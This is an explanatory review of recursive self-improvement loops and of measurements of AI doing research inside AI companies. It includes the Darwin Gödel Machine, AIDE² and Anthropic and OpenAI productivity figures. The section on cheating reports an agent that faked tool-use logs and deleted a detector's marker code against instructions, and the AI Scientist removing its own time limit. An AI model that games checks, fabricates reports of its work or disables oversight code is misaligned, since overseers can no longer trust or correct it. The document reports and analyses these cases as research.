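*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a strict version of the second claim. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and this must continue from one system to the next. Faster progress alone does not meet this standard, because it can come from extra resources. For example, if each advance takes twice as much work as the last but developers have four times the resources they had before, each advance takes half as long.

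### From proof to testing

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would, in theory, improve itself without human help. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code, the available information about its surroundings and the goal it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof that switching to it now is better than keeping the current code. The program makes the change only if it finds such a proof, and the change may replace the proof searcher too. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching further, so the program takes a small gain only if it can prove that waiting for a larger one would be worse.

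Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The machine must therefore miss some real improvements, and in practice it would miss nearly all of them. For example, nobody can prove that a new testing tool will help a coding agent, because the effect depends on how a language model with billions of parameters responds to the tool.

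Working systems therefore test each change instead of proving its value, in a loop:

1. A language model sees earlier versions of some code and proposes a change.
2. Software runs the new version.
3. An evaluator, which is a program that measures the result, gives it a score.
4. Software keeps the best versions.
5. The loop returns to the first step.

The 2022 STaR method had much the same structure, but it updated a model's parameters instead of code. In all these loops, a good score is weaker evidence than a proof, because a change can score well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

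### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced *AlphaEvolve*, the best-known loop of this kind, in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person starts the loop by supplying instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator. Software then picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt. A fast Gemini model suggests many changes, and a stronger one suggests fewer but better ones. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the best of those that work correctly go into the database.

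AlphaEvolve builds on other programs as well as the top scorer. It can divide the programs into separate populations, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This variety helps when a worse program is a necessary step towards a better one.

Google DeepMind reported these results:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
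| A matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| The FlashAttention kernel for graphics chips | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a future Google AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed |
| A method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, one fewer than before |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by dividing them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortened training by 1%, the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of the training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than about 5%.

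The data-centre rule had been in use for over a year by the time of the announcement. For every million machines, a saving of 0.7% is equivalent to adding 7,000 machines. The last result in the table improves on a method from 1969, when Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice gives 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices.

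AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so here an AI helped train its own successor, which supports the first claim. But AlphaEvolve improved programs and chip designs, not itself, and the effect on the next Gemini was small. If Google used the saved 1% for more training, the loss would be only about 0.05% lower, based on Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute. Saving engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

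How much people had to contribute varied with the problem. Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. Google DeepMind set up most of these experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

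The loop itself is easy to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the loop to a coding agent's own scaffold. The starting agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one to run commands and one to view and overwrite whole files. Each round worked as follows:

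1. Software chose an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposed a new feature for itself.
3. It added the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Software tested the copy on ten tasks, then on more if it did well.
5. The copy joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

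After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is more reliable, because the search favours agents that happen to suit the tasks it uses or got lucky on them. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

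The new features included viewing selected lines of a file and choosing the best of several attempts at a task. Another was a find-and-replace command like the one in Anthropic's two-tool scaffold, which had solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine had therefore started from a weak scaffold and caught up with a simple human-designed one. The improvements also worked with another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the tasks with the starting agent and 59.5% with the evolved one.

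A control experiment tested the second claim by having the starting agent write all the modifications. The agents could still get better at the benchmark, but the agent modifying them stayed the same. Scores rose at first, then levelled off below those of the full system. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making the next improvement, since better editing tools help an agent fix its own code as well as Django's.

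However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the starting agent simple. It had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, so the experiment shows that removing a handicap helps. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether an already good agent can keep getting better at improving itself.

The language model and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher benchmark score is better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead selects agents by how well their descendants do.

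### Cheating on the evaluation

The cheating happened in a side experiment, not in the run that produced the 50.0%. When its context grew long, Claude sometimes wrote out a fake command and a fake result instead of using a tool. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia. Its paper *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that made up a log of passing tests and later took the log as proof that its code worked.

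Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this problem. Their software put markers around every real use of a tool, and treated any marker in the model's ordinary text as a sign of faking. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with honest changes, such as removing fake tool results from its text. Another scored the full 2 by deleting the code that added the markers, although it was instructed to leave them alone. The agent could still fake its tool use, but the detector could no longer catch it.

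The researchers noticed the cheating because the archive recorded every change. They had also hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

### The AI Scientist and Sakana's laboratory

Sakana AI's AI Scientist, first released in 2024, carries out the whole research process, from generating ideas and running experiments to writing and reviewing a paper. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of it on 26 March 2026, according to Sakana AI. The system writes papers but does not improve itself, so a good paper makes the next one easier only if someone builds its findings into the system.

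An early version became well known for editing its own code to remove a time limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* gives a mundane explanation: the coding tool showed the model a timeout error and asked for a fix, and removing the limit fixed it.

In 2026 Sakana opened a laboratory that aims to make recursive self-improvement work with modest computing power. Its plan includes a stage in which agents write and test the code of the models they run on. The company says its earlier systems made changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and that they found ways around their constraints.

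### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released a simple loop called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the loss on separate test data falls. According to the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, autoresearch ran about 700 experiments on Karpathy's nanochat project and found about 20 changes that carried over. Together they cut the time to train a model of GPT-2's quality by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average of about 0.6% per change.

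This loop improved the training recipe for nanochat, but the agent ran on a much larger model that someone else had trained. The faster recipe therefore did not make the agent better at finding the next change. For the recipe to improve the agent, it would have to work for frontier models too, and a model trained with it would have to replace the one running the agent.

### The September 2026 research-agent experiment

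Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the second claim directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, which sells a research agent. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model to make better predictions. It edits code and sees a public score until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one solution. Software scores that solution on hidden data, and the agent's grade is its average hidden score across all the tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents, then rewrites the best one so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, it replaces the old one.

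An agent could not get a better grade by spending more, because the budget was fixed, or by tuning its solutions to the test, because the data was hidden. The models also stayed the same, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one.

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites, seven of which the loop accepted. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

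Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research tasks. In WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a weather-forecasting program.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | Reward hacking |
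|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 | 55% |
| Rewrite 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 | 39% |
| Rewrite 85 (final) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 | 32% |
| Weco's human-made agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 | 39% |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting one, but its lead over the human-made agent is less certain. That lead is well within the margin of error on FML-Bench and about the size of the margin on MLE-Bench. It is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-made agent was no better than the starting one on that benchmark. WeatherBench 2 was a single task with three attempts per agent.

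The last column shows how often an agent's kernels that were faster on the isolated test lost most of that gain or crashed when used to train a real model. The rate fell even though the loop had not selected for a lower rate. One reason may be that every coding prompt in the final agent includes a reminder that the score will be based on hidden data.

The rewrites improved how the agent searched. The starting agent always built on its best solution. The final agent divided its effort among five styles of solution, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and regularly continued the best solution in a different style. It also gave the model short summaries instead of the full history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, so the same budget allowed more attempts.

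Throughout the main run, however, Weco's human-made agent, not the improved agents, wrote the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test" to find out whether an improved agent was also a better editor. Each run started from rewrite 47 and lasted 50 steps of the outer loop. Three runs used rewrite 47 as the editor, and three used the human-made agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with rewrite 47 and 0.782 with the human-made agent. Rewrite 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-made agent, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that difference is real. The team calls the result inconclusive and says that a decisive test would cost too much.

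### Why loops level off

Each loop changes one part of a system and leaves the rest fixed, so its gains eventually shrink, much as in Amdahl's law. A better scaffold, for example, can only make fuller use of the model inside it. When Zhang and colleagues switched the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its SWE-bench score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without any further search.

As the gains get smaller, they also become harder to detect. Suppose two agents each solve about half of 200 tasks. If their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of five percentage points, so a real improvement of one point can't be distinguished from chance. Cutting the standard error to half a point would take 20,000 tasks. In the AIDE² run, the seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, while Srikanth and colleagues considered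 differences of 0.004 to 0.007 to be within the noise. In such a loop, a lucky score can put a worse agent in the lead, and any later improvement then has to beat a score that was too high.

More computing power can reduce the noise, but it cannot correct an evaluator that measures the wrong thing. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the leading agent on the public scores, so the loop might have accepted them without the hidden data. The final agent could also influence the hidden scoring to some extent. One task's scoring script failed every test case if a single case crashed, and the agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a legitimate repair, but an agent that can make one might also be able to inflate its own scores.

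For this reason, developers keep the evaluator outside the code that the agent can change. The loop can then improve only what the evaluator measures, such as running time or the share of tests passed. Such an evaluator can't measure whether a research question is worth asking. Using a model's or a person's opinion instead is risky because ideas can look better than they are. Srikanth and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers rated language models' research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, but the advantage shrank once people carried out the ideas.

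*Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a system should count as recursive only if it also makes its own tests harder without gaining control over them, a stricter standard than Sunehag's. It says no public system does this. Researchers have begun to try, and Srikanth and colleagues cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its evaluators alongside its agents.

None of the code-editing loops retrained the model that proposed the changes. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because training such models takes so much computation. The companies that train frontier models have enough computation to do it, and their staff already use agents to work on the code and experiments for the next model.

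## 2026: AI doing research work inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research and engineering their models do. These figures cover the work that produces frontier models more directly than any outside study does. But each company chose what to measure, and outsiders can rarely check the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

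### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it covers only lines that the company can trace to Claude, the tracing has gaps, and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

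Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, who analysed these figures in July, notes that the multiple was 2.5 in late 2025 and 5.8 in early 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the number of lines, not their quality. The figure is also an average, so a few people who run many agents could account for much of the increase.

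Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Reviewing it all has become a bottleneck, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

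Some of the extra code does jobs that people would never have started. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses the company's models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid for that, so the fixes reduced errors but didn't save the company four years of labour.

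Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

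In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses at a much lower gain of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It has low confidence in these numbers, but believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

### Faster training code and better next steps

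Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI. The faster version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

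The multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's better kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, presumably because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative because both started from the same code, but it measures only how well a model pursues a goal that someone else has set.

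Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgment. The company looked through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher started on what turned out to be a detour. It gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

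The researcher had gone astray in all of these cases, so winning most of them does not show that a model is better than a researcher. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went astray at one decision in ten, a model that won 64% of those comparisons and 20% of the others would do better than the researcher at about 24% of all decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is also uncertain, because with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points.

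### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents carried out a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score measures how much a strong model loses by having a weak supervisor. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own. The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

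share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two people work roughly 80 hours in a normal week, so the agents had about ten times as long, and the result does not show that they were more productive per hour. But a company can easily buy the extra hours at less than $25 per agent-hour.

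People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which did a lot to make the problem suitable for agents. The agents had a score to raise, as in the self-improvement loops of 2025 and 2026. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So at least part of their success depended on the conditions of the experiment, and the 97% does not mean that they had almost solved the safety problem.

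### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that is meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude rated AI's part in them on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, where AI leads, it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

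By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) also reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of the work. None of the work reached AL5.

Claude was rating Claude here, and the line between collaborating on a task and leading it is hard to draw. If a lot of work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of it above. The index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and does not measure speed. By Amdahl's law, even if that 26% took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

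### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached the goal. It uses "intern" to mean a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

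Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics. The definition also sets no success rate, and "under human direction" allows for a lot of help. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months.

Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. These figures measure only how long agents run, so an agent that spends the night repeating a failed fix adds as much to the total as one that spends it finding a bug.

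Spending rose even faster. The median researcher's daily use of agents rose from almost nothing in February to more than $600 worth by mid-August, according to the chart that Willison describes. In October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures are based on customer prices, not OpenAI's own costs, and part of the rise may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

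There are some signs that AI has affected the research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is modest, but it is based on what people did rather than how productive they felt.

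### What the success rates mean

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, with estimates of how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could produce such a rise by itself. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and never improve. If routine tasks make up 10% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 24%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of routine tasks to 65%, the rate rises to 46%. But researchers who come to trust their agents more may instead give them harder work, and then the figures would understate how much the agents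 have improved.

The rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. The tasks researchers choose to delegate may differ in difficulty between the two areas, so the gap is only a rough guide to what agents can do. The other 75% of inference tasks include any that an agent finished after a person stepped in, though Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes them all as failures.

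OpenAI's 46% is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because OpenAI counts successes among the tasks that researchers delegated, while Anthropic estimates a share of all its research work, including work nobody delegated. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve results instead measure how much computing power particular improvements saved.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Kwa tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies for researcher uplift. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output for any mix of inputs, such as code and other work. One of the simplest is the Cobb–Douglas function:

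*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the code by *M* and leaves the other work unchanged, output becomes (*MC*)^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*). Dividing this by the original output cancels everything except *M*^*β*, which is the uplift. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so with *M* = 8:

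uplift = 8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

The 50% is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.87 if coding took 30% of researchers' time and 4.29 if it took 70%. The eightfold rise implies an uplift above 2 only if coding took more than a third of their time.

Amdahl's law gives a lower answer. If half the job goes eight times as fast, the whole job goes 1.78 times as fast. The answer is lower because the law assumes each piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Extra code is then useless by itself, so a team writing only useful code could at most double its code output, however fast coding became. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either extra code has some value without more of the other work, or much of the new code has little value.

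To avoid assuming an answer, Kwa used a more general production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*Y* = [*βC*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*)*N*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The elasticity *σ* measures how easily code can substitute for other work. At 0 the two are like left and right shoes, and each is useless without the other. At 1 the function becomes Cobb–Douglas, and at higher values code can largely replace the other work. Kwa assumed that researchers divide their time between the two in the way that produces the most research. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, the uplift *U* and the growth in code *M* are then:

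*U* = [*βg*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Anthropic has not published *g*. But *M* is 8, so for each value of *σ* the two equations give both *g* and the uplift:

| Elasticity *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
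| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. They put the time they save into the rest of the research. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa points out that this is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when *M* is near *e*², or 7.39. Kwa also thinks elasticities below 0.5 are implausible, because they would mean Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time coding.

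### Wordy code and code of little use

So far, every line of code has counted as equally valuable. Kwa first relaxed that assumption by supposing that AI speeds up the writing of high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment, much less than that of routine code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in lines would mean that they now write routine code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The value of the code then rises about 6.2 times, and the uplift is 2.49. Other splits of coding time that Kwa considers plausible give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

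AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten programmers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where AI was allowed as on tasks where it wasn't. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to about 4.4 times, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was only 2.5 times the old level, so most of the later rise to eight times must have another cause.

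Low-value code is harder to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa sets a minimum on the value of such code. If AI can do a 25-hour job in one hour, a sensible researcher will spend that hour on it only if the result is worth at least an hour of normal work, or 4% of the value of 25 hours of normal work. That minimum is very low, and it may not even hold, since some researchers write code with agents because they enjoy it.

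If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the useful increase is 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7 times, and the Cobb–Douglas uplift falls from 2.83 to 1.6. AI probably helps with more than code, though. If it makes the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the uplift without these corrections rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2 and perhaps about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that implies that agents make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive. This is a rough estimate from a hypothetical choice, but it is much closer to Redwood's 1.55 than to the 4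 in Anthropic's poll. The uplift seems most likely to be between 1.5 and 2.5, depending mostly on how much the extra code is worth. The overall speed-up is smaller because experiments also need computing power.

### Choosing problems and judging results

At both companies, people still decide what to work on and how to interpret the results. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work and found growth in every category between January and August 2026, particularly in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Anthropic says people choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Researchers often call this skill "research taste", and it becomes more important as the other work takes less effort. If agents can prepare 50 experiments a week and there is computing power for ten, someone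 has to choose which ten to run. Anthropic already has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Anthropic thinks taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Its early evidence is the rise from 51% to 64% in its test of next steps. It also argues that AI can greatly speed up research without much taste. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If people only had to set the direction, each could steer far more work than before.

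Anthropic also concedes that good judgment may not come from more computing power and data, and may need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. This possibility is worth taking seriously because reinforcement learning has worked best where software can check an answer quickly. A research direction may take months to prove good or bad, and nobody sees how the rejected alternatives would have turned out, so a model gets clear feedback far less often on choosing problems than on fixing bugs. Anthropic's own test is consistent with this, since its models rarely improved on a researcher who was already on the right track.

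In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. Codex may have proposed the insights itself, or it may have run the analysis in which a person noticed them, and only the first would be a sign of research judgment.

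## 2026: measuring whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

Code output, agent-hours and staff estimates show how work inside the companies has changed, but not whether better models arrive sooner. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as its measures of research activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. To measure the pace directly, researchers need a scale that covers models from several years and a way to test whether scores are rising faster among newer models.

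### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Because single benchmarks saturate, a capabilities index combines many of them into one score. A common way to build one is item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*aⱼ*(*θᵢ* − *bⱼ*)))

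Here *θᵢ* is the ability of model *i* and *bⱼ* is the difficulty of question *j*. The discrimination, *aⱼ*, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a model has an 88% chance if its ability is two units above the difficulty and a 12% chance if it is two units below.

Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the recorded results. Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose an old model solves 50% of an easy test, a newer one solves 88% of the easy test and 12% of a hard one, and the newest solves 50% of the hard test. If every question has a discrimination of 1, each model is two units above the last, so the newest is four units above the oldest although they never took the same test. The newest would score about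 98% on the easy test, so its gain over the newer model would look like 10 percentage points, compared with 38 for the previous step, even though both steps were two units.

The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A steady rise on the index means the odds of success on any given question grow by the same factor each year, but the models' usefulness may not grow steadily.

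### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each, where *t* is time and the other letters are constants:

| Candidate | Formula | Pace of progress |
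|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with an optional break | One or two straight segments | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises, depending on *p* |
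| Exponential | *a* + *b* exp(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve on data that was not used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the early models, measured its error over the next six months, added one more model and repeated the process. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

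Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted these measures best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

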